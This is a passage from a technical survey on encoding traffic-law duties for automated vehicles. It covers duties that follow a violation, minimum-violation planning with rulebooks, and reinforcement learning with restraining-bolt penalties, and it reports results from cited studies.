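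A later link also helps when an earlier duty becomes impossible. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) gives the example of a borrower who can't return a car because it has been wrecked. If the automated car breaks down while it is over the line, it can't do b. Governatori and Rotolo's rules drop an impossible duty from a chain, which leaves a ⊗ c. But c would be impossible too, because the car can't drive to a safe place. The designer therefore needs to add another link, such as switching on the hazard lights and calling for help.

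*A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) proves that a substantial fragment of the logic built around the operator translates into classical modal logic, so the operator may be less unusual than it looks.

Hatschka and colleagues use answer set programming and write norms as weak constraints, which the solver may break at a cost. With their form for duties after a violation, the line rule could look like this:

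- `:~ -O(ownSide). [1:3]`
- `:~ -Do(ownSide), -O(return). [1:2]`

The minus sign means "not". In the brackets, the first number is the penalty and the second is the level. The solver minimises the penalty at the highest level first, then at the next one down. The first line adds a penalty of 1 at level 3 if the solver does not derive an obligation to stay on the car's own side. The second adds a penalty of 1 at level 2 if the car is not on its own side and the solver does not derive an obligation to return.

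Another rule in their encoding lets the solver derive an obligation only if the agent fulfils it. Once the car is over the line, the solver can't derive O(ownSide), so it can't avoid the penalty at level 3. It can still avoid the penalty at level 2 by deriving O(return), which requires the car to return.

| Outcome | Cost at level 3 | Cost at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on its own side | 0 | 0 |
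| Crosses and returns | 1 | 0 |
| Crosses and stays out | 1 | 1 |

The car is still in violation after returning, but only the cost shows this, because O(ownSide) is no longer among the conclusions. A log that kept the conclusions but not the costs would record the duty to return but not the rule the car broke.

| Encoding | Still in violation after b? | May the car choose b instead of a? |
|---|---|---|
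| O(b\|¬a) alone | Not specified | Not specified |
| O(a) and O(b\|¬a) | Yes | No |
| a ⊗ b | Yes, but the violation is compensated | It is an option, but ranks below a |
| Weak constraints | Yes, as a remaining cost | Only to avoid a cost at level 3 or above |

### Monitors, validators and mitigated violations

The car itself has to work out its duty to return, since 1.2 s is too short for anyone else to review the case. Fines and reports can wait for a separate review. *Mind the Gaps*, by Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, divides this work between two programs in a simulation of two junctions. The researchers take the rules from the Highway Code's section on junctions and write them in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software translates into Prolog.

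The first program, the monitor, stands in for a roadside camera. It detects the traffic light and the vehicle's position and speed, and records a potential violation if the light is red and the vehicle has not stopped. It does no legal reasoning. The second program, the validator, also uses the vehicle's type to check whether the rules allowed that vehicle to enter the junction. The violation is mitigated if they did and punishable if they did not.

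An ordinary car that enters on a red light therefore commits a punishable violation. The researchers list a penalty of £100 and three penalty points for failing to comply with a traffic sign. An ambulance that does the same commits a mitigated violation, and the validator infers no reparation.

By the definitions used here, the ambulance committed no violation, because it had permission. Labeling its action "mitigated" does little harm, but the label does more when a driver has an excuse other than permission. The car in the lapsed pass had no permission for its last 1.2 s over the line and could not have left the oncoming lane sooner. The validator would have to label its violation either punishable, which seems harsh, or mitigated, which would remove every later duty along with the fine. A better validator would first check whether an exception applied. If none did, it would then check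 separately whether the car had an excuse, which could cancel the fine but leave the duty to report.

A follow-up paper, *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025), lets a vehicle supply its own justification, such as rushing a patient to hospital. The validator receives the vehicle's reasoning and decides whether to impose a penalty. This is sensible, since the party that broke the rule doesn't judge its own excuse. However, the sample code also makes any justification an exception to the stop-sign rule. The paper mentions time constraints as a justification, so a car that was merely late would have no duty to stop, and the validator would have no violation to judge. The vehicle is supposed to keep to the rules whenever it detects someone it might hit, and the paper describes this part of the system as a proof of concept.

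### Whether a later duty turns the ban into a price

A duty that follows a violation can look like permission to break the rule as long as one then performs that duty. Governatori and Rotolo come close to accepting this. They write that a person bound by such a norm has "two logical options" and that even the second, breaking the rule and then performing the duty, "can be acceptable", although it ranks lower.

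In Sartor and Wyner's code, each vehicle has a stock of tokens and may break a rule if it has enough of them to pay the penalty. Paying also reduces its willingness to break rules in future, in proportion to the share of its tokens that it has just spent. If a car starts with 12 tokens and a willingness of 0.8, and the penalty for each violation is 3 tokens, its willingness falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and finally 0, when the tokens run out. The car can commit four violations, and the token check is the same whether it breaks a rule to save someone's life or to shorten the trip by a minute.

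Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, simulate a car that receives one to three penalty points for most violations. On one trip in emergency mode, which puts saving time ahead of avoiding penalties, the car collected 15 points and took 30 units of time. In non-emergency mode, which reverses that order, it collected no points and took 67 units of time. The rules and penalties were the same in both modes, so the order of priorities alone determined whether the car broke rules to save time.

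Ranking the ban on crossing the line above travel time is therefore the most direct reply to the objection. A car that crosses the line to overtake would return to its lane anyway, so the duty to return adds no penalty and can't deter illegal overtaking by itself.

Some rules should be absolute, with no option to break them and accept a penalty. Tummala and Inclezan make the rules about pedestrians and stopped school buses hard constraints, so even the emergency car must obey them. In one test the car stopped for people crossing the road, but it had driven towards them at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone because it could still break the speed limit by accepting a penalty. A hard constraint meant to protect people also has to cover the earlier conduct that puts them in danger.

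Escalating duties are another reply. In a ⊗ b ⊗ c, a car that fails to return in time has to stop and wait for an operator, which is a much heavier burden than returning would have been. But escalation only increases the burden. A company with valuable enough deliveries might still accept it, unless the chain ends in a consequence the company can't avoid by paying, such as the withdrawal of the car from service.

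The objection has less force where the law treats compensation as settling the matter. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins (2019) discuss a company that planned to use its two ships to fulfil two contracts. When one ship sank, the company could fulfil only one contract, and a court ordered it to pay damages for the other. They encode each contract as a duty to perform ⊗ a duty to pay damages, with both duties to perform in force throughout. The customer's loss was commercial, and the damages roughly matched what the contract was worth to it. An oncoming driver whom the automated car forces off the road has made no contract for which money would be a fair substitute.

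Keeping the original rule in force after a car breaks it also distinguishes a penalty from a price. A customer who pays a price has done nothing wrong, but a car that crosses illegally and returns still has a violation on its record. That record affects the car's next decision only if someone acts on it. For example, an operator could count unpermitted crossings across the fleet and suspend the software version responsible once the count passes a set limit, even if every car returned on time.

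## Choosing a manoeuvre when every option breaks a rule

A car may seem to have only unlawful options because its rule base lacks an exception or because its planner has proposed a poor path. Its software should therefore look for a lawful option before it ranks unlawful ones.

### Looking for a lawful option

A car's software can face a false dilemma if it lacks an unwritten exception to a rule. German traffic regulations forbid a driver to cross or straddle a solid line. A separate provision, § 6, requires a driver who uses the left lane to pass an obstacle to let oncoming vehicles through first. Software that had only these two texts would keep the car behind the obstacle. Sasdelli, Steffes and colleagues (2025), in *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms*, explain that this would be wrong, because German courts read § 6 as an unwritten exception to the solid-line rule. The exception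 covers passing a stationary obstacle but not overtaking a moving vehicle or one stopped by traffic, so the car has to identify the object ahead before it can tell whether it may cross.

More detailed rules take longer to check. Deciding whether a manoeuvre is lawful can be an NP-complete problem, and Sasdelli and colleagues warn that the computing power needed will generally grow exponentially as designers add detail to the rules.

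The planned path may also be at fault. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, correct an unlawful path before the car drives it. Engineers first split each rule into simple statements joined by "and" and "or". When a monitor finds that a planned path will break a rule, the software then does the following:

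1. It finds the time to violation, the first moment at which the path breaks the rule.
2. A solver picks statements whose truth would satisfy the rule, starting with those that look easiest to change.
3. The software estimates the time to comply, the latest moment at which a manoeuvre such as braking or steering could still make those statements true.
4. It keeps the original path up to that moment, works out which positions the car can lawfully reach afterwards, and optimises a new path through them.
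5. It checks the new path against the rule. If this attempt fails, the solver picks other statements.

In one example, the car was going to cross a stop line after 3.0 s without having waited there. The solver first proposed a change to the past, which no manoeuvre could make. It then proposed keeping the car behind the line, which meant the car could follow its original path for 2.4 s but then had to brake. The repair took 88 ms.

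Lin and colleagues compared repair with two ways of replanning the whole path, using 150 scenarios from recordings of German traffic. The table shows how often each method found a lawful path.

| Rules broken | Repair | Replanning by mixed-integer optimisation | Replanning by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance and speed limit | 98.5% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Stop line | 98.9% | 69.7% | 67.0% |
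| Priority at an intersection | 75.0% | 33.3% | 32.4% |

Repair took 114 ms on average and less than 200 ms in over 96% of cases. It also worked on a real Volkswagen van whose own planner ignored the stop-line rule. The van waited about 5 s instead of the required 3 s because the sensor software slowed the computer.

Some repairs failed because no lawful path existed from the starting position, and others because the software approximates both the rules and the space the car can reach. A failed repair therefore does not prove that every option breaks a rule, especially at intersections.

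Unlike a duty that applies after a violation, repair must happen before the car breaks a rule. If it works, the car has no violation to recover from or report. If repair finds no solution, Lin and colleagues suggest either a fail-safe path or minimum-violation planning.

### Scoring three plans for the blocked lane

Minimum-violation planning means choosing the plan that breaks the rules least when no plan obeys them all. The designer defines a measure of violation for each rule, which can be how long the violation lasts, how severe it is or how often it happens. The software then scores every candidate plan on every rule and chooses one using a set method for comparing the scores.

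Suppose a local code has no exception for the van and forbids driving on the pavement, crossing the solid line and obstructing traffic. The car can wait for the van to leave, which takes 2 minutes. It can cross the line for 3 s. Or it can pass on the other side with two wheels on the pavement, which takes 6 s at 15 km/h. Measured by duration, the scores are:

| Plan | On the pavement | Over the line | Obstructing traffic |
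|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 s | 0 s | 120 s |
| Cross the line | 0 s | 3 s | 0 s |
| Mount the kerb | 6 s | 0 s | 0 s |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 20 for the pavement, 10 for the line and 0.1 for obstruction, the totals are 12 for waiting, 30 for crossing the line and 120 for mounting the kerb. The car chooses the lowest total, so it waits. But the total for waiting grows with every second. If the van will stay for more than 5 minutes, the car crosses the line instead. If oncoming traffic makes crossing impossible and the van will stay for more than 20 minutes, the car mounts the kerb.

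With a strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, the car compares plans on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only if the plans tie. If staying off the pavement ranks first, not crossing the line second and not obstructing traffic third, the car waits for as long as the van stays. If not obstructing traffic ranks above not crossing the line, the car crosses the line at once.

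A partial order leaves some pairs of rules unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) defines plan x as at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y, there is a higher-priority rule that x breaks less. If the pavement rule ranks above the other two, and those two are not ranked against each other, then waiting and crossing are both better than mounting the kerb, but neither is better than the other.

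| Comparison rule | Van stays 2 minutes | Van stays 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Wait, cross, kerb | Cross, kerb, wait |
| Strict priority: pavement, line, obstruction | Wait, cross, kerb | Wait, cross, kerb |
| Strict priority: pavement, obstruction, line | Cross, wait, kerb | Cross, wait, kerb |
| Partial order: pavement above the other two | Wait or cross, then kerb | Wait or cross, then kerb |

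The car's choice also depends on whether the designer times violations or counts them. If the designer counted them, each plan would score 1 on the rule it breaks. With the same weights, the car would wait forever, because a two-hour blockage would count the same as a two-minute one.

For the van, a strict order with the pavement rule at the top is the safest of these choices, because the car will never drive onto the pavement to avoid a delay, however long. Before the car goes on the road, the designer should decide from local law whether obstruction or crossing the line comes next. A partial order can leave those two unranked if nobody has settled the question, but the car still needs a way to choose between them.

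### Planners from 2013 to 2026

*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) describes an early algorithm of this kind. It plans a route for a car that must reach its destination even if it has to break rules such as "always travel in right lane". The algorithm builds a graph from sampled movements, uses a weighted automaton to penalise those that break a rule, and looks for the route with the smallest violation. As the number of samples grows, the result converges to the best possible route with probability 1. Because the car must reach its destination, that goal in effect outranks every rule. Even if the van blocking the lane never moved, the algorithm would not consider waiting behind it.

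According to Wongpiromsarn, the early planners that ranked rules in this way measured every violation by how long it lasted. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues removed that restriction in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority ordering, and each rule has its own measure of violation. For example, a rulebook can measure a collision by the energy it transfers and a lane violation by its duration. Censi and colleagues used rulebooks on nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

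In a rulebook, one rule can outrank another, or two rules can be equal in rank or incomparable. Wongpiromsarn's example of equal rank is staying within the drivable area and respecting the direction of a lane. A designer who copied that example would get the strange result that, at the van, neither mounting the kerb nor crossing the line is better than the other.

Manas and colleagues describe a later version by Xiao and colleagues that sorts rules into classes and ranks the classes, so any two rules can be compared. The designer still has to decide how to trade off rules in the same class.

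Under strict priority, a tiny difference on the top rule can outweigh a large difference on the next one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* gives the example of two plans that score 3.005 and 3.006 on the top rule and 100 and 2 on the next. Lower scores are better, so the first plan wins by 0.001, although it is far worse on the second rule. The planner in that study therefore sorts scores into a limited number of levels, so that tiny differences become ties.

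It then packs the levels into a single whole number, with the most important rule in the leading binary digits. In one example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third:

| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | Packed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass but fail to return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
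| Pass, go further, fail to return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane without colliding | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stay in the lane and collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The first plan's number is 0 × 32 + 1 × 4 + 1 = 5. Ordinary optimisation software can search for the plan with the smallest number, and the result follows the strict order of the levels.

The older approach optimises the top rule, fixes that result, then optimises the next rule, and so on. On 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 ranked rules, it took 4.9 s on average and found no solution in 51.3% of cases. Packing the rules into a single number took 0.38 s, which is still longer than the 0.2 s between the planner's time steps. Where both methods found a plan, the quality was nearly identical.

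Weighting the rules makes planning faster. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* describes a planner called W-SQP that sorts its rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The planner squares each tier's violation and multiplies it by a weight that falls from 100 million in the top tier to 1 in the bottom one. With a limit of 90 ms on the solver, the median solving time was 28 ms and the longest was 104 ms.

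Such weights approximate a strict order but don't guarantee it. Exceeding the road-edge limit by 1 mm adds a penalty of 100,000,000 × 0.001² = 100, the same as being 10 m too close to another vehicle in the bottom tier. W-SQP would accept that 1 mm excess to avoid being 10 m too close. An excess of 1 mm is harmless, but the formula allows larger ones if enough lower-tier violations add up.

The study tested W-SQP in simulation on 150 scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles, and compared it with a replay of what the original driver did. Over 16 safety and traffic rules, average compliance was only 0.04 percentage points lower than in the replay. Compliance with some rules fell further, by 2.9 points for keeping off surfaces not meant for driving and by 2.3 points for the speed limit, mainly in the hardest scenes. Twelve of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including those on stop signs and intruding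 into another lane, have no term of their own in the planner, so the results are weak evidence about how it would handle a solid line.

Scores also need comparable units. W-SQP's top tier mixes metres with square metres, which its designers list as a limitation. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) trains a planner on several rule scores at once and divides each score by a scale that is updated during training, so that a rule with large numbers doesn't dominate the others. However, how much one rule counts relative to another then depends partly on the training data, so a regulator could not determine it from the rulebook alone.

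Both W-SQP and the planner with packed numbers plan only 3 s ahead. Waiting behind the van can therefore count as at most 3 s of obstruction, so a planner using the weighted sum from the van example would never cross. Passing from a standstill takes about 5 s, so a 3 s plan would also end before the car was back in its lane. For such a planner to handle the van, its designer has to add the time already spent waiting to the score or leave the decision to pass to software that plans further ahead.

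### The lesser-evil module

A reasoner can also rank violations. Neufeld describes the normative supervisor, a 2021 program that works alongside a learning agent and includes the "lesser evil" step mentioned earlier for the merchant game. At each step, the supervisor translates the agent's surroundings and the norms into defeasible deontic logic and passes them to the reasoner SPINdle. It adds the fact that the agent can take only one action at a time, so an obligation to do one thing rules out everything else. It then removes the actions that do not comply, and the agent chooses the remaining action that best serves its goal.

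If no action complies, the lesser-evil module scores each action by how much of the normative system it violates. The supervisor then recommends only the actions with the smallest violation. This leaves the agent with an action to take, which it would not have if a shield rejected them all.

The module's recommendation depends on which norms the designer has written. The car that is 0.3 m over the line breaks the prohibition on being there whichever way it steers. If the score counts broken norms and the rule base contains only that prohibition, all the steering actions tie. If the rule base also contains a duty to steer back, steering back breaks only the prohibition and the other actions break both norms, so the module recommends steering back.

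The module scores single actions, whereas a minimum-violation planner scores whole paths. When the pass became unlawful halfway, finishing it took 1.2 s and retreating took more than 10 s. A score for the next action alone would not show that difference. For a moving car, the module is therefore better suited to choosing between manoeuvres a planner has already worked out than to steering.

### Asking a person to approve the violation

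The minimum-violation planner with packed numbers is meant to run only after two earlier steps fail. First, an ordinary planner looks for a path that keeps every rule. If the path breaks one, repair software tries to fix it. Because the minimum-violation planner's plans break rules on purpose, *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* recommends that a safety operator or an automated checker approve them. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

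German law includes a similar step. Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act requires autonomous vehicles to be able to comply with traffic rules by themselves, as Sasdelli and colleagues note. If a vehicle could continue its trip only by breaking traffic law, the section as enacted in 2021 also requires it to enter a minimal risk condition and propose manoeuvres to its technical supervision, a person who decides whether to approve one.

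This works for the blocked lane, because a car that has stopped behind a van can wait for an answer, but the lapsed pass leaves no time to ask. For cases like that, people have to approve the ranking in advance.

The supervisor also needs more than a video image to judge a proposed manoeuvre. W-SQP records how far it relaxed each rule in every planning cycle, and a similar breakdown for each proposal would show the supervisor what they were approving. A complete rule base would also reduce the number of requests. A car programmed with only the written German rules would request permission to break the law at every parked van, although the courts already allow it to pass. People who receive many needless requests are likely to start approving them without checking.

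### Breaking rules to lower risk

Minimum-violation planning is a last resort. *Ethics of automated vehicles* proposes more broadly that connected and automated vehicles should be able to break traffic rules to minimise risk on the road. It discusses speeding and mounting the pavement. It argues that current traffic rules do not suit these vehicles, but it also rejects writing new rules specially for them. Instead, public bodies would define "ethical goal functions" with input from citizens, and manufacturers would optimise their vehicles' behaviour against those functions, which could differ between regions and change over time.

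Obeying a rule is not always the safest choice. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a highway with a limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80. Either keeping to the limit or keeping up with the traffic may raise the risk of an accident. If a rule fixes the choice in advance, the car can't adjust to the traffic it meets.

One objection is that "lower risk" has no single meaning. Suppose that mounting the kerb carries a 1% chance of harm with a score of 100, because somebody may step out of a doorway, and a 99% chance of no harm. Wongpiromsarn lets the designer choose a measure of risk for each rule and a threshold below which the risk counts as zero. Let the threshold be 2:

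- The expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is below the threshold.
- The 90% value at risk is the level that harm stays at or below with 90% probability. Here it is 0, also below the threshold.
- The 90% conditional value at risk is the average harm in the worst 10% of cases. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10, which exceeds the threshold by 8.

The same manoeuvre on the same street is acceptable by two measures and unacceptable by the third. A public body that defined a goal function would have to choose a measure, and for the pavement it should choose one that counts rare, severe harm.

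Another objection is that other people rely on the rules. Someone stepping out of a doorway does not look for cars on the pavement, and a car's estimate that the pavement is probably empty gives them no warning. A related problem with the highway example is that if the speed of surrounding traffic justifies driving at 80 mph today, it will do so every day, and a large fleet driving at 80 will help keep traffic at that speed.

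Under liability rules as strict as the Dutch ones, a manufacturer could follow an official goal function and still be liable for the violation. The proposal also lets manufacturers differentiate their products by "brand values". That may be harmless for comfort, but it is hard to defend for how readily a vehicle drives on a pavement.

A more modest alternative is to rank the rules so that the permitted trade-offs are explicit. In one simulation of the planner with packed numbers, making way for an ambulance ranked above staying in the lane, so the car moved aside, let the ambulance pass and returned to its lane. Anyone can read that priority and argue about it before the car drives, whereas a function that weighs every risk against every other is much harder to inspect. However, designers have to foresee which rules will conflict and decide the order in which the car may break them.

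### Adding the duty that a ranking leaves out

In the example of the broken-down vehicle, the winning plan returns the car to its lane only because staying out would add to the lane score. Progress ranks above lane-keeping in that example, so this planner, like the penalty-based one described earlier, could keep the car in the oncoming lane to avoid dropping back behind a slow lorry.

These planners also score only the next few seconds, so a car that has been over the line for 30 s gets the same score for a given path as one that has just crossed. An engineer could see the difference afterwards in W-SQP's log, but its formula for choosing a path has no term for past violations. A deadline for returning therefore affects the plan only if the designer adds one.

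One way to add the duty to return is to treat it as another ranked rule in the planner. The rule base determines when the duty begins and passes the deadline to the planner, which scores each option by how many seconds late the car would be. From highest to lowest, the ranking could be collisions, pavement, late return, obstruction, line. Suppose the deadline has just passed and the car can either return to its lane behind the lorry in 1 s or stay out for another 3 s. Returning scores 1 on the late-return rule and staying out scores 3, so the car returns, however much time it loses behind the lorry. If returning would cause a collision, the higher-ranked collision rule keeps the car out until there is a gap. The duty to report the crossing stays in the rule base because it falls on the operator.

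## Training learning agents to meet duties after a violation

A learning agent acquires its behaviour in training, so the designer has to build a duty to return into the rewards and penalties used there. For a planner, which compares paths while the car is driving, the designer can instead add the duty as one more ranked rule.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a number after each step, called a reward if it is positive and a penalty if it is negative. It uses these numbers to learn a policy, which assigns an action to each state, with the goal of maximizing their total. Later rewards normally count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 is worth 90 if it comes one step later and about 35 after ten steps. To teach a norm this way, a designer must decide which actions to penalize and by how much.

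### One fixed penalty for every violation

In norm-guided learning, the method of Neufeld's 2022 paper, a reasoner for defeasible deontic logic checks at each training step whether the norms forbid the agent's action. If they do, the agent receives a fixed penalty, which it keeps separate from its task reward. In one version, the agent uses the task reward only to choose between actions with equal total penalties. The size of the penalty makes no difference in that version, because doubling it doubles every total and leaves their order unchanged. In a small Pac-Man game that forbade eating the only ghost, the method cut the number of ghosts eaten from 0.85 to 0.14 per game.

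Neufeld acknowledges that the method mishandles reparational norms. Suppose an agent ought to do *a* and, if it does not, ought to do *b*. It can no longer do *a* and must choose between *b* and *c*. Because the rule base allows only one action at a time, the obligation to do *a* forbids both *b* and *c*. The rules that impose this limit are strict and override the duty to do *b*. Both actions therefore bring the same penalty, and the agent picks whichever suits its task. A car in the oncoming lane would have no reason to steer back rather than carry on.

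Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, demonstrated the fault in the merchant game. The map forced the merchant into a dangerous area, which broke its primary norm. Its duty there was to unload its goods for the bandits. After norm-guided training, the merchant fought the bandits instead, because fighting brought the same penalty as unloading and let it keep its goods.

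The same paper adds violation counting. Fighting in a dangerous area breaks two norms and unloading breaks only one. The agent now chooses in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the lowest expected number of violating steps over the rest of the run, with later steps discounted.
2. Among those, it keeps the actions that break the fewest norms now.
3. Among those, it takes the best action for its task.

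With this change, the merchant unloaded. The first stage can also lead an agent to break a norm on purpose to avoid more violations later. On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant could avoid the second only by passing through two others later, so it entered the second. A court is unlikely to excuse a car for crossing a solid line once just because this avoided two later crossings.

The first stage has another weakness, which did not show up in the merchant game. It counts steps, so a step that breaks two norms counts the same as a step that breaks one. If a car could leave the oncoming lane in 12 steps, breaking only the ban on being there, or in 10 steps by also cutting in dangerously close to a cyclist, it would cut in.

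Running the reasoner at every step is slow, so Neufeld computed the violation counts in advance for every combination of labels and actions. This took 484 ms and then cut training time by more than 99%. But the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no label, so 20 labels produce over a million. The method also can't express norms about time, such as a deadline for returning to the lane.

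### Why rewarding compliance fails

Restraining bolts, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, can handle norms that involve time. The original version pairs each temporal-logic formula with a reward, which the agent earns when its behaviour satisfies the formula. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows that this goes wrong with conditional norms. For example, an agent playing a merchant in a game satisfies "if at a tree, do not take wood" at every step it spends away from trees, so it earns the reward just by staying in the game.

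The example has one dangerous area, one rock and one tree. The merchant gets 50 points for extracting ore or wood and another 100 for each item it brings to market. It also earns r points for every step that complies with the ban on taking wood. It starts in the dangerous area and can take only the ore, take both ore and wood, or stay where it is. If it stays, the game ends after 15 failed attempts to escape, with a penalty of 50.

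With a discount factor of 0.9, r has to meet two conditions:

- The merchant must prefer obeying to taking the wood. The wood is worth 50 × 0.9⁴ + 100 × 0.9¹⁰ = 67.7 points, and taking it forfeits one compliance reward, worth 0.9⁴ × r = 0.656r. So r must exceed 103.1.
- It must prefer obeying to staying in danger. The ore is worth 50 × 0.9² + 100 × 0.9¹⁰ = 75.4 points, and staying leads to a penalty worth 10.3, a difference of 85.7. But staying also earns five extra compliance rewards, worth 1.428r in total. So r must be below 60.0.

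No value of r meets both. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it to the agent's task.

The paper's solution is to penalise violations instead. The agent then earns nothing by staying in danger, so there is no upper limit and any penalty above 103.1 works. The totals below, in points, show the difference.

| Policy | Task only | Reward of 50 per compliant step | Reward of 110 per compliant step | Penalty of 110 per violation |
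|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the ore | 75 | 401 | 792 | 75 |
| Take ore and wood | 143 | 436 | 787 | 71 |
| Stay in danger | −10 | 387 | 863 | −10 |

Obeying has the highest total only in the last column. A car that earned points for each second in its own lane would have the same incentive to prolong the trip.

### A separate penalty and a reset for each norm

A normative restraining bolt is a training method that penalises a learning agent each time it meets a formally stated violation condition. The designer writes one condition per norm and attaches a penalty to it. For the "pacifist" merchant, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan used two:

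- eventually(in danger): 5 points
- eventually(in danger and attacked and not unloading): 120 points

Software turns each condition into an automaton. When the condition is met, the automaton moves to a "violated" state, which triggers the penalty. The agent's policy takes the current states of the automata as input along with the state of the game, so it can depend on what happened earlier. A car needs the same information, because its cameras may show the same scene during a lawful pass and an unlawful one.

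Keeping the conditions separate avoids the absorption problem of a single formula. The merchant receives a penalty of 5 for entering danger and unloading, and 125 for entering and fighting. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) makes the general point that breaking both norms brings a larger penalty than breaking only the first, whatever positive weights the designer chooses. The larger penalty alone doesn't ensure that an agent obeys, since the merchant would still fight if keeping its goods were worth more than 120 points.

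The automaton cannot leave the "violated" state, which is a sink state, so it also needs a reset after each violation. In the test, the merchant had to pass through the first dangerous area, where it unloaded. It then avoided the second area, although the route through it offered more resources. Without the reset, it would have entered the second area too, because after the first violation it would have been penalised whether or not it did. A car trained without the reset could likewise make more illegal crossings after its first, because they would not add to its penalty.

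The type of reset depends on the norm. If a duty applies at a single moment or has a deadline, the automaton returns to its initial state. If the duty is to maintain something, it returns to the state just before the violation, since the duty is still in force. Suppose a car that breaks down over the line must keep its hazard lights on until a recovery truck arrives. Each step with the lights off brings a new penalty. Resetting to the initial state would erase the record that the car had broken down.

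The penalty for missing a deadline to return to the lane depends on how the deadline's label is defined. If the label is true only at the moment when 3 s have passed, a late car receives one penalty, and this norm gives it no further reason to return. If the label means "at least 3 s have passed" and stays true, the car receives a penalty at every step until it is back. The second definition is better for a duty that should outlast its deadline.

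Bolts encode a permission as a reward that cancels the penalty. The merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but gained 100 back if it was carrying none at the time, and it took wood exactly once. The same encoding gave a car too much reward when two exceptions to the solid-line rule applied at once, so it needs the same cap here.

### Deriving penalties from a ranking

The penalties of 5 and 120 came from trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replace the guesswork with a calculation. In their ordered bolts, the designer only ranks the norms, and software does the rest:

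1. It treats each norm, and the task, as a separate objective.
2. It computes the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of penalties.
3. From that set it picks the policy that does best on the top norm, then on the second, and so on, with the task last.
4. It uses linear programming to find the smallest penalties that make this policy beat all the others.

For the pacifist merchant, the necessary penalties were 2.9 for entering danger and 67.7 for not unloading, so both earlier penalties were more than 1.7 times as large as they needed to be.

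In another test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, stay out of danger, but these norms conflicted. With only the danger norm, it circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it went through the first dangerous area, avoided the second and arrived on time. The derived penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering danger. The more important norm had the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant also earns points at the market, so a smaller penalty is enough to make it go there. An inspector who inferred a trained car's priorities from its penalties could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

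The paper proves that any policy that is optimal under the derived penalties follows the ranking, minimising violations of the top norm first, then of the next. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a policy, and it applies to discounted violations, which count less the later they occur. If a car acts every 0.1 s with a discount factor of 0.9, a violation 3 s away counts 4% as much as one now, so an optimal policy would allow ten violations at that point to avoid one now. With a factor of 0.999, the later violation would count 97% as much.

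The main obstacle is the time and memory the second step needs. For two norms on the merchant's small map, that step ran for about 2.5 hours on one processor core and used up to 256 GB. In the worst case, the number of policies in the hull is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With five actions and 20 states, the hull could contain about 95 trillion policies. Adding one norm with a two-state automaton doubles the states to 40 and raises the maximum to about 9 × 10²⁷. The software has to compute the hull only once, though, so a designer who later suspends a norm may have to repeat the fourth step but not the second.

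### Teaching Pac-Man to pause

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), moved the bolts to neural networks, which can handle far more states than a stored table. Their Pac-Man maze measures 5 by 18 squares and contains 55 food pellets and two ghosts. Two power pellets make the ghosts edible for a while, and each ghost eaten adds 200 points. The hardest set of norms had three parts:

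- Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- If Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must stop for one turn.

The first norm generally outranks the second, so an agent that follows the ranking has to break the ban at least once, and each violation triggers the duty to pause. The researchers used two standard learning methods, a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. The networks received 83 facts about the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, plus the states of the automata.

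Computing the convex hull was infeasible, so they searched for penalties by training five policies for each of 100 combinations between 50 and 5,000 points. Each policy took around five hours, for a total of roughly 2,500 hours of processor time. They then trained 20 new policies with the best combination and tested each in 10,000 games. The table shows averages per game.

| Agent | Missed pauses | Ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
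|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without norms | 3.43 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| DQN with norms | 0.0 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
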